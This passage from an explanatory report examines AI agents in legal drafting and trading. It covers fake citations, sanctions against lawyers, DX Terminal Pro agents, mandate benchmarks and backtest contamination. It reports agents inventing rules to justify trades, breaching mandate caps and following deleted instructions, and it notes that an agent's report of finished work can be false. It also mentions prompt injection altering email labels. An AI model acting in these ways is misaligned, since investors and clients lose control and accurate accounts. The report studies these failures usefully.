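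Newer measurements show uneven progress. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 citations. The share of fake citations fell from about 25% with early GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% with the best GPT-4o release in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. The newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to verify.

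These are rates per citation, so they can't be compared with the earlier rates per query. The risk to a whole document is higher. If fake citations occurred independently at GPT-5.1's rate, a brief with 20 citations would have about a 74% chance of containing at least one. At the lowest GPT-4o rate, the chance would be 22%. For research agents that look up their sources, omissions are more common than fake citations.

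### Why the court count is not an error rate

The main public record of hallucinations in legal filings is a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris. It held 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, Hicks reports.

Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, counts a case only when a court or tribunal has found or implied that someone relied on invented material, with a few exceptions where AI use was alleged but unconfirmed. Charlotin explains that it leaves out fake citations that nobody noticed, that lawyers withdrew before a judge wrote about them, or that appeared in cases that settled. The British tracker described in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) uses a different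 rule that includes suspected cases, and had reached 100 by late October.

An error rate would also need the number of filings that used AI, which nobody knows. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by the legal software company Clio, compares about 955 documented cases with roughly 40 million American court cases filed since January 2023. That is about one in 42,000, which offers little reassurance because many of those 40 million cases involved no AI, and in many others nobody checked the citations.

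Drawing filings at random and checking every citation would give a better estimate. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) does something similar for scientific papers. It measures how often citations matched no known work before language models existed, treats that as the normal rate of human mistakes and matching errors, and attributes only the increase to AI. An estimate for court filings would need such a baseline too, since Liu and colleagues' agent found citation errors in briefs written before language models.

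Even the direction of the trend is unclear. Charlotin recorded 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by 23 November. He attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools, which is plausible. But decisions lag behind filings. The Delaware brief was filed in January, and its author was not fined until November. Errors may also be getting harder to spot. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) cites a February observation by the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law. If agents now misdescribe real cases instead of inventing them, the count could fall while the number of errors stayed the same.

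### What a signature promises

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs or otherwise presents a filing certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, they believe its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. Delaware's Court of Chancery has a similar rule. Will wrote that a lawyer cannot meet this duty by relying on a paralegal, let alone an AI program.

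Professional guidance extends the duty to check AI output beyond court filings. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in 2024, tells lawyers to understand the limits of the AI tools they use and to protect clients' confidential information. How much checking they must do depends on the tool and the task. This advice is sensible, but to follow it a lawyer needs to know how often a tool fails at a given task, and vendors seldom publish those figures.

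Courts have been firm about who is responsible but less consistent about the penalty. In February 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas found that all five lawyers who signed filings with fabricated and misrepresented authority had broken Rule 11. The judge fined the lawyer who took responsibility for the error $5,000 and revoked his admission to the court. The judge also fined two others $3,000 each and a fourth $1,000, but did not sanction the fifth, according to Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief*.

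A federal magistrate judge in Delaware likewise found three lawyers in breach of professional conduct rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The judge spared the local counsel, a lawyer admitted in the district who works with colleagues from elsewhere. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reported that this lawyer said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. That may be a fair reason for leniency, but receiving the brief so late also means that his involvement gave the court little assurance that anyone had checked it.

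In the Chancery case, the court fined the lawyer who signed the brief $2,500 and did not penalise his firm, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500*. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that the lawyer chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and had handed the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal.

Penalties also depend on what lawyers do after someone finds the error. In July the Eleventh Circuit federal appeals court ordered a lawyer to pay fees and referred him to a conduct committee after he failed to explain where his fake citations came from, according to Human Resources Director's *Lawyer's fake citations draw sanctions in retaliation appeal* (2026). By contrast, the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware declined to punish a lawyer who disclosed his AI errors quickly. Rewarding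 honesty makes sense, but it makes the size of a fine a poor guide to how bad the errors were.

Newer court rules are meant to make the promise more specific. Some require parties to disclose that they used AI. In April 2025, for example, the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Order Requiring Certification on Use of Generative AI* applied to one litigant who had cited false authority. Others require the signer to vouch for the citations, however they were produced. Florida now requires anyone who signs a court filing to confirm that its authorities exist and are accurately cited. Demir reports that Texas has proposed that signers vouch for quotations and holdings as well, and that California's state bar has proposed an explicit duty to verify.

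Disclosure gives a judge a reason to look harder, but it doesn't show that anyone has checked the document. Certification is better evidence, but a lawyer can sign a certificate carelessly. In the Chancery case, Will ordered the lawyer to give a more useful account of who entered the prompts, how the output got into the brief, what instructions the paralegal received, which tools the checkers used, and whether their corrections reached the final version. A firm that kept such a record for every filing could show how it had checked a document without reconstructing events from memory months later.

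### Errors that no citation check finds

A brief can pass all four checks and still harm the client. Hicks reports that in recent tests of AI-written briefs, even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. Only a lawyer who knows the case is likely to notice. Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Filings Show Lawyers Must Do More Than Check Citations* describes documents that licensed lawyers had signed but that did not reflect their own analysis. Courts find this much harder to prove than an invented case.

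Contracts get even less outside scrutiny. A judge sees one only if a dispute reaches court, and the other side has little reason to point out a mistake in its own favour. No database like Charlotin's exists for contracts, so nobody can say how often agents' drafting errors reach signed agreements.

Suppose a company pays $500,000 a year for a software subscription and wants to be able to recover up to a year's payments if the supplier fails. An AI agent drafts a clause that caps the supplier's liability at twelve months of "Service Fees", but copies the definition of that term from an older contract, where the term covered only consulting. The company buys no consulting, so the cap is zero. A program that checks whether every term has a definition and every cross-reference works would find nothing wrong.

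A lawyer could catch the error by putting the client's real figures into the clause. Before reading the draft, she would write down what the client expects to happen if the supplier fails, if a payment is late or if either side ends the contract early. She would then work out what the draft provides in each case. Software can do the more mechanical checks, such as comparing names, dates and amounts with the agreed terms. It can also mark every word that differs from the last approved version. This check should compare the files themselves, because an agent's summary of its edits may leave out accidental changes.

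Clause libraries, the collections of approved wording that firms reuse, can spread a single error widely. If a lawyer drafts 300 contracts separately and makes a mistake in 1% of them, three clients are affected. The same mistake in a library clause could reach all 300, and reviewers may read the clause less carefully because somebody has already approved it. An agent should therefore not be able to change the library. Each clause needs a named owner, a date for its next review and a note of the situations it suits. The firm also needs to record which version went into each contract, so it can find the affected clients when someone discovers a fault. Software can confirm that an agent inserted the approved text exactly, but a lawyer still has to decide whether the clause fits the deal.

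An accurate document can still do damage if it goes to the wrong person. Disclosure can jeopardize the legal privilege that protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients. The AI tool itself may be the wrong recipient. Brinsa describes a US Justice Department lawyer who uploaded confidential documents to a public AI platform, including two covered by a court's protective order. Stuhlmiller and Guarnera (2026) warn in *From Signal to ChatGPT* that exchanges with AI tools may also become evidence that the other side can demand.

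An agent that can send email can make the ordinary mistakes of using the wrong address or attaching the wrong file. A firm can set the harness to block any message to an address outside the approved list for that client's matter. Opposing lawyers will often be on that list, so each file also needs a label showing who may receive it, and the software should check the label before sending the file. The agent should not be able to change these labels, since a prompt injection in an incoming document could cause it to do so. A person should have to release any file without a label.

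A missed deadline leaves no document to review, so the check has to start from what the firm must file or deliver. The firm needs a calendar that calculates dates from court rules and signed contracts rather than the agent's notes. If the agent misread the date the other side served a claim, a calendar that copied it would show the wrong deadline. A second person should take the starting date from the original document and decide which rule applies where that is unclear. The calendar should keep alerting a named lawyer until someone enters proof of filing or delivery, because an agent's report that the task is finished does not prove that the court received anything.

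## Turning an investor's instructions into trades

When an agent trades without asking the investor to approve each trade, the investor can't correct its misunderstandings before they affect the account. The process starts with the mandate, which is what the investor has asked and authorised the agent to do. Software turns the mandate into a prompt, a model uses the prompt to choose a trade, and more software checks the trade and sends it to the market. The meaning of the investor's instructions can change at each step, so a trade that passes every check may still be one the investor didn't want.

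The fullest public account of how an investor's instructions become trades comes from DX Terminal Pro, an experimental cryptocurrency market that DX Research Group (DXRG) ran for 21 days in February and March 2026. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis et al., 2026) describes how 3,505 users each put real money into an account and left the trading to an agent. The agents traded 12 memecoins, cryptocurrencies whose prices depend mostly on online attention. Users could rewrite their instructions, pause the agent or withdraw unspent money, but they could not choose ordinary trades themselves. The platform called the model 7.5 million times, which led to about 300,000 actions on the blockchain and about $20 million in trading volume.

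### One decision from start to finish

Suppose a user wants to own a token called FEET for the long term without taking much risk. She types an instruction to buy FEET and hold it, and marks it as high priority. She also sets five sliders, each from 1 to 5, for how often to trade, how much risk to accept, how large trades should be, how long to hold tokens and how widely to spread the money. She sets the risk slider to 2, but DXRG designed the scale, so she can't be sure that a 2 matches the amount of risk she has in mind.

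If she leaves the holding slider at its shortest setting, she has given the agent two conflicting instructions. Barton and colleagues count such cases as faults in the mandate, which is fair, because no model could tell which instruction she meant. They suggest that the platform point out the conflict before the agent starts trading. Vague requests seem to be a problem too. Users who told the agent when to sell or which settings to change were 4.2 times as likely to finish in profit as those who simply asked it to beat the market or choose winners, though the two groups may have differed in other ways.

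About every five minutes, the harness builds a new prompt from her text and settings, current prices, her holdings, the agent's recent actions, and trading instructions written by DXRG rather than by her. In the final version of those instructions, DXRG told the agent to prefer tokens with some track record at risk level 2. If a new token was about to launch, DXRG also told the agent that new launches were valid purchases at her risk level.

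The harness also determines which parts of the market stand out to an agent. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues show this in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026), a follow-up that includes a later DXRG platform where agents traded cryptocurrency contracts, mostly with simulated money. The agents saw a list that included the three biggest gainers, and they chose the third-ranked gainer about 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was in a similar market position but not on the list.

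On DX Terminal Pro, the model replies with exactly one action: buy, sell or wait. Ordinary software then checks that the token is on the permitted list, that the account holds enough money, and that the trade is within its size and price limits. If the trade passes, the software submits it, and it settles when the blockchain records the exchange. The action also goes into the history that the model reads next time, so one misreading can influence later decisions.

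### What the 99.9% settlement rate counts

Barton and colleagues report that 99.9% of trades settled successfully, counting only those that the software could read, that passed its checks and that it then submitted. Suppose agents attempt 1,000 trades, the checks reject 100, and 899 of the other 900 settle. The settlement rate would be 99.9%, even though a tenth of the attempted trades never reached the market. Barton and colleagues counted rejected outputs separately, and their follow-up describes the 99.9% as an internal figure from a single source.

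Even a perfect settlement rate would not show that the trades suited the investor. If the agent sold the user's FEET because of a rule it had made up, the sale would still settle, because the checks cover the token, balance and size but not the reason for the trade. According to the follow-up, only 16.2% of the accounts finished in profit, but profit does not measure suitability either, since an agent may lose money by making the reckless trades its user asked for.

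The first paper also reports a separate 99.9%, from an internal DXRG test of how often Claude models put together a correct cryptocurrency swap. The rate rose from 87% to 96% with a newer model, and to 99.9% once DXRG added its own harness. This test measures whether the agent can fill in the order correctly, but again not whether the investor wanted it.

### How wording changed the trades

Before launch, DXRG revised the prompt 24 times in about three weeks. It ran groups of about 2,000 test agents, replayed 3,000 saved market situations with different prompts, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label 4,900 samples of the agents' reasoning by what drove each decision.

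In one test population, 57% of sell decisions cited rules that did not exist, with names such as "Rule A" and "Hierarchy rule #2". The prompt's legal-sounding wording encouraged this, and so did the agents' habit of treating their past decisions as precedent. An agent that had once sold after a 10% gain might find that sale in its history and conclude that it had to sell at 10%. Every trade cost 2.3% in fees, so selling a token unnecessarily and buying it back used up about 4.5% of the money. DXRG removed the legal-sounding wording, told agents that previous decisions were context and not precedent, and banned invented thresholds and named rules. The share of sell decisions citing invented rules fell to 3%.

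This is weaker evidence than it looks. A model told not to name rules may stop naming them and still trade the same way, because the reasons it writes down need not be what produced the trade. The 3% rate also did not carry over to the live market. In the follow-up, Barton and colleagues report fabrication in 13.3% of live trades, falling to 6.1% over the three weeks, and in 41% to 54% of decisions to wait throughout. These figures cover different decisions from the 3%, so they do not show that the fix wore off. Only about 4% of model calls led to any action on the blockchain, so decisions to wait made up nearly all of the agents' work, and roughly half of them involved fabrication.

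The effect of a sentence's position in the prompt is better established. One version of the prompt had the sentence "Every trade costs 2.3% in fees" in its eighth paragraph, and the model mentioned fees in 3% of its reasoning traces. In the next version, DXRG moved the sentence to the first paragraph, and the share rose to 74% with the same model and market.

Some agents then became reluctant to trade, and fees were the main reason for 32.5% of decisions to wait. When DXRG presented the fee alongside the size of typical daily price moves, 10% to 50%, that share dropped below 10%. The right share is unclear, since a 2.3% fee is a good reason to trade rarely. Most of the fee was the platform's own charge, so DXRG was in effect deciding how much weight its agents should give its own prices. A broker that earns commission would face the same conflict of interest when writing an agent's prompt.

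The order of the guidance also affected what agents prioritized. When the exceptions for high-priority instructions came after the general advice on pacing, 68.6% of agents' decisions to wait were still due to the pacing advice. DXRG had to put the exceptions first.

Agents also treated numbers meant as guides or limits as targets. DXRG gave each activity level a rough minimum for the share of decisions that should be to wait, meant only to set the pace. Agents aimed for these shares, and those on the highest activity level traded on 8.3% of calls, compared with 10.7% on level 3 and 12.9% on level 4, so users who had asked for the most trading would have got less. DXRG restored the intended order of the levels by replacing the percentages with comparative wording. Some agents also read "allocate up to 33%" as an instruction to hold equal thirds, and rebalanced towards that split every few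 minutes.

The order of facts in a prompt could mislead agents as badly as a number could. The platform periodically eliminated its least valuable token and compensated the holders. When the token DOGPANTS crashed before its elimination in a test, agents placed 4,938 sell orders in three hours, although holding the token could have earned more. The prompt had described the crash before the compensation. After DXRG reversed the order, the share of money that agents in the affected group had invested rose from 42.9% to 78.0%. This shows that the new prompt worked as DXRG intended, but not that users were better off with more of their money in memecoins.

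### Settings that influence and limits that hold

Barton and colleagues sort the platform's controls and measurements into three layers, which the table below restates.

| Layer | Examples | Effect on a trade |
|---|---|---|
| Execution limits | Maximum trade size, maximum slippage (how far the price may move against the trader), permitted tokens, balance checks | Software blocks any trade that breaks them |
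| Prompt controls | The five sliders, written strategies with their priority and expiry, recent memory, market and portfolio data | They shape what the model proposes, and the model can misread them |
| Measurements | Ratio of buys to sells, trade rate, share of money invested, how often reasoning mentions fees | None at the time; they help DXRG find problems afterwards |

Only the first layer sets hard limits, but a user could easily mistake one layer for another. For example, the trade size slider and the maximum trade size sound like the same control. In the live market, the slider worked well on average, with agents spending about 2% of the available money per trade at level 1 and about 95% at level 5. A user who chose level 1 but left the maximum at 100% would usually have seen small trades, but no limit would have prevented a very large one.

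A hard limit also restricts only what it measures. Even with the maximum trade size at its lowest setting, 5% of the available money, an agent that bought at every five-minute check could spend more than half the money in about 70 minutes. To prevent that, the user would need a separate limit on total spending. Restrictions on the agent's permissions gave broader protection, because the agent could swap tokens but could not withdraw money, change the user's settings or call other programs.

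Prompt controls can also conflict, and small design differences seem to determine which one the agent follows. On DX Terminal Pro, agents with the activity slider at its lowest setting traded on 3.95% of calls when the user insisted on action in the text, compared with 1.51% otherwise. The text had some effect, but the slider still kept trading low. On the later platform, which had the same five sliders, written strategies routinely overrode the slider for trading frequency. A user who moved from one platform to the other would have had no way to know that the same settings now had a different effect.

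Deleting an instruction did not always stop an agent from following it either. One agent on the later platform opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that the user had deleted, and was still citing that strategy three weeks later. Deleting an instruction has to remove it from everything the model can read, including its memory.

Asking an agent to consider risk is a poor substitute for enforcing a limit. On the later platform, agents traded with borrowed money, and the exchange would close a position automatically if losses grew too large. In 45% of cases, the agent calculated how close this point was before opening the position, but chose the same size anyway. These positions ended in forced closure more often than the others (5.8% against 1.2%), probably because agents did the calculation when they were already planning a risky trade. Barton and colleagues conclude that builders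 should prefer "mechanism over exhortation", for example by using software that reduces borrowing when prices become volatile.

Mechanisms also need testing. The later platform could protect a new position with an order to close it if the price fell too far. During one 48-hour period, 24 of 35 new positions lacked this protection because the software hit a quota and did not retry.

### How far the results apply

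DXRG built and ran the platform that its researchers then evaluated, and most of the evidence comes from its internal logs, though anyone can inspect the trades on the blockchain. At launch, DXRG warned that agents might act unpredictably and that users could lose everything they deposited, so its users were not typical savers. The agents traded 12 memecoins with unusually high fees. They all used the same model, Qwen3-235B, which is now more than a year old.

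Many of the most striking figures, including the fall from 57% to 3%, come from test populations before launch, some with randomly generated settings. DXRG often changed several things at once, so it is hard to know which change helped. The live market used one fixed prompt, so its results can't be used to compare prompts. Newer models may be less sensitive to where a sentence appears in the prompt, but a firm would have to test that with its own prompt.

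### Mandates for ordinary portfolios

Similar failures appear with more ordinary investments. *LiveMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents built on five models $10,000 each in simulated money to trade 17 American shares and six cryptocurrencies for 30 days. Every four hours, the agents made decisions under a ranked set of rules, with system limits first, then the client's firm limits, then the client's preferences. A program checked whether they complied. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, meeting every firm rule in 88.8% of decision rounds, and Qwen3-Max did worst, with 61.3%. Returns were not a guide to compliance. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 earned almost the same, but GPT-5.4 met the firm rules in 68.2% of rounds and DeepSeek-V3.2 in 87.7%.

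The most common breach was exceeding a 15% cap on any single asset, which GPT-5.4 did 31 times per 100 decisions and Qwen3-Max 36 times. The models usually took the cap into account but miscalculated how much they would own after a trade, or treated 15% as a target, as some of DXRG's agents did with "up to 33%". A holding of exactly 15% breaks the cap as soon as its price rises faster than the rest of the portfolio. A short program could calculate the new share before each trade and block any order that would exceed the cap.

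The mandate itself made the task harder. It discouraged trades smaller than 10% of the portfolio and required any change larger than 10% to be spread over several rounds. That left little except trades of almost exactly 10%, and two of those in the same asset would break the 15% cap. The prompt also called profit the agents' "primary mission". The firm limits took priority over all these instructions, so the breaches were still errors, but a human manager given the same instructions would probably have asked the client to clarify them.

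In one run that Zhao and colleagues excluded, Gemini 3.1 Pro placed a correct order and then checked the account, which still showed the old holdings because the data lagged. It concluded that the order was delayed and placed it several more times. The researchers treated this as a fault in their platform, which makes sense when comparing models, but a real investor would have owned the extra shares.

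Agents may also fail to follow their own analysis. Qu and Chen (2026), in *CLQT*, tested agents that managed portfolios of large American companies, in a year-long simulation on past data and in four weeks of live trading with simulated money. The agents' allocations systematically departed from the analysis they had just written, with a gap of 0.30 in the simulation and 0.23 in live trading, on measures that run from zero to one. An investor who reads a sensible explanation therefore can't assume that the trade matches it. Their system saves both the change the agent proposed and the version left after software trimmed it to fit the limits, so a reviewer can tell whether the proposal or the trimming caused a bad result.

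Reminding an agent of its mandate can help or hurt, depending on the mandate. *FinPersona-Bench* (Safder, Gull and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models with cautious, balanced and aggressive mandates over 200 simulated trading days. In a flat market, agents that received the mandate only once missed their target share of cash by an average of 39 percentage points, and agents reminded at every step still missed it by 34. The reminders improved the behaviour of cautious agents for 17 of the 18 models but made aggressive agents worse for 16, because they prompted those agents to trade when there was no reason to.

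Safder and colleagues think the mandate influences the agent less as market information accumulates. But they describe their basic agent as stateless, responding to fixed instructions and the current market data, so it is unclear how much information could accumulate. Its earlier trades, which stay in the portfolio, might explain the drift equally well. The market was also artificial and had only one asset.

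A more promising approach is to turn the mandate into numbers once and have software enforce them. In *OpenPM* (2026), a conservative mandate becomes a maximum of 5% in any company, at most 30 companies and 10% in cash. If the investor uses their own words, such as "a cautious retiree", a model converts them into the same kinds of limits. If the text is contradictory or the model's confidence is low, the system flags it and uses the balanced setting, which allows 10% per company. A cautious investor whose instructions were confusing could therefore end up with twice the intended maximum in a single company.

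A broker could avoid this by having the investor confirm the resulting numbers before the first trade. The software that enforces these limits also has to interpret them consistently, and *FinSkillBench* (2026) includes mandates that give the same position limit three different names. Some parts of a mandate would still be lost. For example, none of the three conservative limits includes the date by which the investor needs the money.

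## What backtests and short live trials show about a portfolio agent

An agent can follow every instruction and still invest badly. Developers usually support their claims about investment skill with a backtest or a few weeks of live trading. A backtest can mislead because the model's training data may include market results from the test period, and a few weeks of live trading is too short to separate skill from luck.

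### Why language models spoil backtests

A backtest replays past prices and news in order, lets a strategy trade on them, and adds up what it would have earned. The result is valid only if every decision used only information available at the time. With a fixed rule, such as buying shares that trade above their 200-day average, a tester can ensure this by keeping later data out of the inputs. This isn't enough for a language model, because it also draws on its training data. If a model trained in 2024 is tested on 2021, that data may include which shares later rose sharply.

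In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Grok-3 about 2,000 market facts from January 2022 to June 2023, such as Nvidia's closing price on a given day. Average accuracy was at least 85% on every type of question. They also ran five published trading agents, all built on GPT-4o, in two six-month periods. The first was in 2021 and the second was in late 2024, after GPT-4o's training data ended. The market rose by 13% to 14% in both periods, but the agents' returns were 50% to 72% lower in the second.

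Two periods with the same market return can still differ in how easy they are to trade. *Look-Ahead-Bench* (Benhenda, 2026) ran a similar comparison on five large technology shares, with some simple strategies as controls. In 2021, agents built on Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek 3.2 beat a buy-and-hold portfolio of the same shares by 14 to 21 percentage points. In late 2024, their results ranged from three points behind it to four points ahead. A rule that bought recent winners lost only two points of its advantage, but a control that traded at random did 10 points worse in the second period, so part of the agents' decline may have come from the market.

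Estimates of the distortion vary widely. Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, reduced the influence of memorised outcomes on five small models. The largest correction lowered one model's average backtest return by 67%. *DatedGPT* (2026) found a smaller effect on a narrower task, scoring news to predict share prices. It compared models trained with and without later text, and for one model the later text raised the Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, from 3.20 to 3.65.

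Testing only on data from after the model's training cutoff helps, but *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) warns that models sometimes know about events after their stated cutoff. An agent with a live search engine can also find articles written after the simulated trading date. Whenever the vendor replaces the model, the test period has to restart after the new model's cutoff.

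Careless dating of news can produce false profits in a backtest even without a language model. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) tested a rule that bought shares after good earnings news and bet against them after bad news. With headlines matched to prices by calendar date, the rule earned 0.32% per trade, because it could trade at the 4 p.m. closing price on news published that evening. When it could use each headline only after publication and had to trade at the next opening price, it lost 0.07% per trade.

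### A stricter replay of 2026

Wang built a backtest that closes these gaps as far as possible. It shows each headline only after publication, runs each period both with real company names and with aliases, and checks recorded runs for leaks of future information. He ran six small and mid-size models 91 times across 2020, 2022 and January to November 2026. Every model's training cutoff fell after 2022, and three fell within the 2026 period.

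In the 2026 runs with aliases, the models' average returns ranged from −0.6% to 8.1%, while SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index, returned 12.1% and a simple trend-following rule returned 19.0%. Claude Haiku 5.5, the model with the latest cutoff, returned 2.4% in its single run. The agents lagged partly because they held so much cash, with only 57% of their money in shares on an average day.

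To separate skill from market exposure, Wang estimated each run's alpha, the return left after subtracting the return expected from its exposure to the market and to styles such as growth shares. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. Wang also replaced the share in each decision with a random one from the same sector on the same day. On average, the agents' real decisions ranked at the 54th percentile of these random versions, where 50 would mean no skill.

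GPT-5.6 Luna could recall how individual shares had moved in 2022 (its guesses had a correlation of 0.69 with the real moves), but its forecasts were no better when it saw the companies' names. So contamination does not always inflate a backtest's returns, but a tester cannot assume that a particular backtest is unaffected.

Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets a run's random choices, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart, so a single run is weak evidence of which model is better. *AlphaForgeBench* (2026) explains that such gaps arise because one different trade early in a run changes the portfolio the agent sees next, and therefore its later decisions. This can happen even on settings meant to make the model's output repeatable.

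Wang's agents had no tools and no information beyond public prices and news, so his results do not rule out skill in an agent with better data. A larger model alone may not produce that skill. Barton and colleagues replayed 416 saved situations from DXRG's later trading platform with three models, including Claude Fable 5, and found no measurable difference in decision quality. Running Claude Fable 5 cost about $204, compared with $8 for Qwen3.7-Plus.

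### Weeks of live trading

In a live trial, a model cannot have seen future prices, but nobody can repeat the trial or run next year's model on the same days. The best-known trial is Alpha Arena, run by the AI lab Nof1. In its first season, six models each received $10,000 of real money to trade cryptocurrency contracts with up to 20 times leverage (borrowing to take larger positions), according to Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026). In the next season, numbered 1.5, models traded tokens that track American technology shares.

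| Trial | Length | Accounts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, season 1, October–November 2025 | 17 days | 6, with $10,000 of real money each | 2 made money; returns from +22% to −63% |
| Alpha Arena, season 1.5, November–December 2025 | About two weeks | 32, with $10,000 each (8 models under 4 sets of rules) | 6 made money; about a third of the total lost |
| Zhao and colleagues, rule-following test, April–May 2026 | 30 days | 5, with $10,000 of simulated money each | All made money; returns from 3.1% to 5.8% |
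| DXRG's later platform, June–August 2026 | 69 days | 91 to 117 active at a time, mostly with simulated money | Lost money overall |

Sina notes that the first season had no bitcoin benchmark, so readers can't tell how the models did compared with holding bitcoin. The size of the losses is also uncertain. Sina reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 31%, but the final balance in ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* implies 42%. Nof1's technical post, *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, warned that early successes might be luck.

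Rankings also change from one trial to the next. DeepSeek came second and GPT last in Alpha Arena's first season. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* describes a six-week trial in which DeepSeek came last, with a loss of 15.1%, and GPT roughly broke even, though the model versions may have differed. Even within the 30-day test by Zhao and colleagues, pairs of models swapped places 19 times in the rule-following group alone.

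Agents mostly compare unfavourably with other investors. Over four days in August, agents on DXRG's later platform made money on 41% of completed trades, compared with 50% for a sample of human retail traders on the exchange Hyperliquid. Sina reports that Flat Circle, which tracks 11 live AI trading contests, found that the median model made money in only two.

In *Inside the Trading Loop* (2026), a simulated account gained 34.5% between March and August 2026, compared with 14.4% for SPY. At one point it fell 26.8% from its peak, while SPY's largest fall was 6.3%. But the account had been following the system's fixed fallback rules, so its record doesn't measure the language model's skill, and an investor could not have known this from the returns alone.

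### How long a record has to be

The Sharpe ratio compares an investment's return with its risk:

Sharpe ratio = (average annual return − return on cash) ÷ volatility

Volatility is the standard deviation of the annual return, or roughly how far the return tends to stray from its average. An agent that beats cash by an average of 5 percentage points a year, with a volatility of 10 points, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5.

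Over a longer record, good and bad luck partly cancel out. After T years, the uncertainty in the average return (its standard error) is the volatility divided by √T. Dividing the average excess return by this standard error gives the t-statistic:

t ≈ Sharpe ratio × √years

Researchers usually treat a t-statistic of about 2 as the point where luck alone becomes an unlikely explanation. With a Sharpe ratio of 0.5, reaching a t-statistic of 2 takes (2 ÷ 0.5)² = 16 years. A ratio of 1 takes four years, and a ratio of 2 takes one. In a 17-day trial, an agent would need a ratio above 9 to reach the same threshold.

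Even after 16 years, the result would reach 2 only about half the time, because luck is as likely to push it below 2 as above. For an 80% chance of reaching 2, the agent would need about 32 years. The formula also assumes that returns are independent from one period to the next and that the agent stays the same, but no vendor is likely to keep one language model in service for 32 years.

Recording returns every minute does not shorten the time needed to estimate the average return, because the precision of that estimate depends on the length of the record. Counting individual trades helps less than it seems to, because trades made on the same day are affected by the same market movements. Barton and colleagues found that treating trades as independent made their margins of error about 2.5 times too narrow.

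Beating cash is also weak evidence of skill, since an index fund can do it. In Wang's runs, the typical standard error of alpha was 7.2 percentage points a year, so only an alpha of about 14 points a year could have been distinguished from noise. With that much noise, detecting an alpha of two points a year would take about 52 years.

Choosing the best of many agents makes the problem worse. Suppose 100 agents have no skill and each trades for a year. Each has about a 2.3% chance of reaching a t-statistic of 2. If their results are independent, there is a 90% chance that at least one will reach it, and the best of them will have a Sharpe ratio of about 2.5 on average. To keep the chance of a false winner among the 100 at 2.3%, an investor would have to require a t-statistic of about 3.5, which an agent with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 would need 49 years to reach.

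On the same assumptions, if the more than 150,000 Robinhood customers with agentic accounts all had agents with no skill, about 3,400 of those agents would still pass the ordinary test. The real number could be very different, because agents that hold the same shares gain and lose together. But the lucky agents are the most likely to be advertised.

The same problem arises when a developer tries many prompts and reports the best one. When DXRG gave groups of agents identical prompts, the groups' results still differed by about $3,500. After checking which days each group had traded, Barton and colleagues retracted two earlier claims that they had found the only profitable group.

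### Losses and risks that returns can hide

Suppose an agent gains 1% in most months but has a one-in-60 chance each month of losing 60%. On average it loses money. Yet 82% of such agents would get through their first year without the large loss, with a gain of almost 13% and no losing month. Their measured Sharpe ratios would be enormous because the data would not yet include a large loss.

The losses on DXRG's later platform were similarly uneven. The exchange forcibly closed only 3.2% of 6,400 positions, but those positions accounted for 74% of gross losses. A random sample of 20 positions would have about an even chance of including none of them. Agents that followed price trends and had the trading-frequency slider at its maximum held about 11% of the positions but had 62% of the forced closures. The platform's simulated exchange closed positions later than a real one would, so these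 figures probably understate the danger.

Returns can also hide a breach of the mandate, as they did in the test by Zhao and colleagues. They can hide concentration risk too. Ten shares can each stay under a 15% cap and still all depend on demand for AI chips. In Wang's replay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat SPY in 2020 by leaning towards growth shares, which would have hurt it in 2022.

Other measures bear on these risks more directly:

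| Risk | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Rare large losses | Forced closures, the largest fall from a peak, the average loss on the worst 5% of days |
| Breached mandates | The share of decisions that meet every firm rule, as checked by software |
| Hidden concentration | The largest holdings, sector shares, borrowing, and exposure to the market and to styles |

Some of these measures need much less data than returns do. Wang added an instruction to GPT-5.6 Luna's prompt to hold 30% cash in uncertain or falling markets. In all six comparisons, the agent held less in shares, by an average of 30 percentage points, and the portfolio's largest fall from a peak shrank by an average of 9 points. The instruction had no measurable effect on returns in these comparisons.

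Evaluators should also compare an agent's borrowing with how much the asset's price moves. On DXRG's later platform, agents typically used five times leverage on both the calmest and the most volatile assets. The most volatile assets were almost six times as volatile as the calmest, so the same leverage carried more risk on them.

### What a short trial can still find

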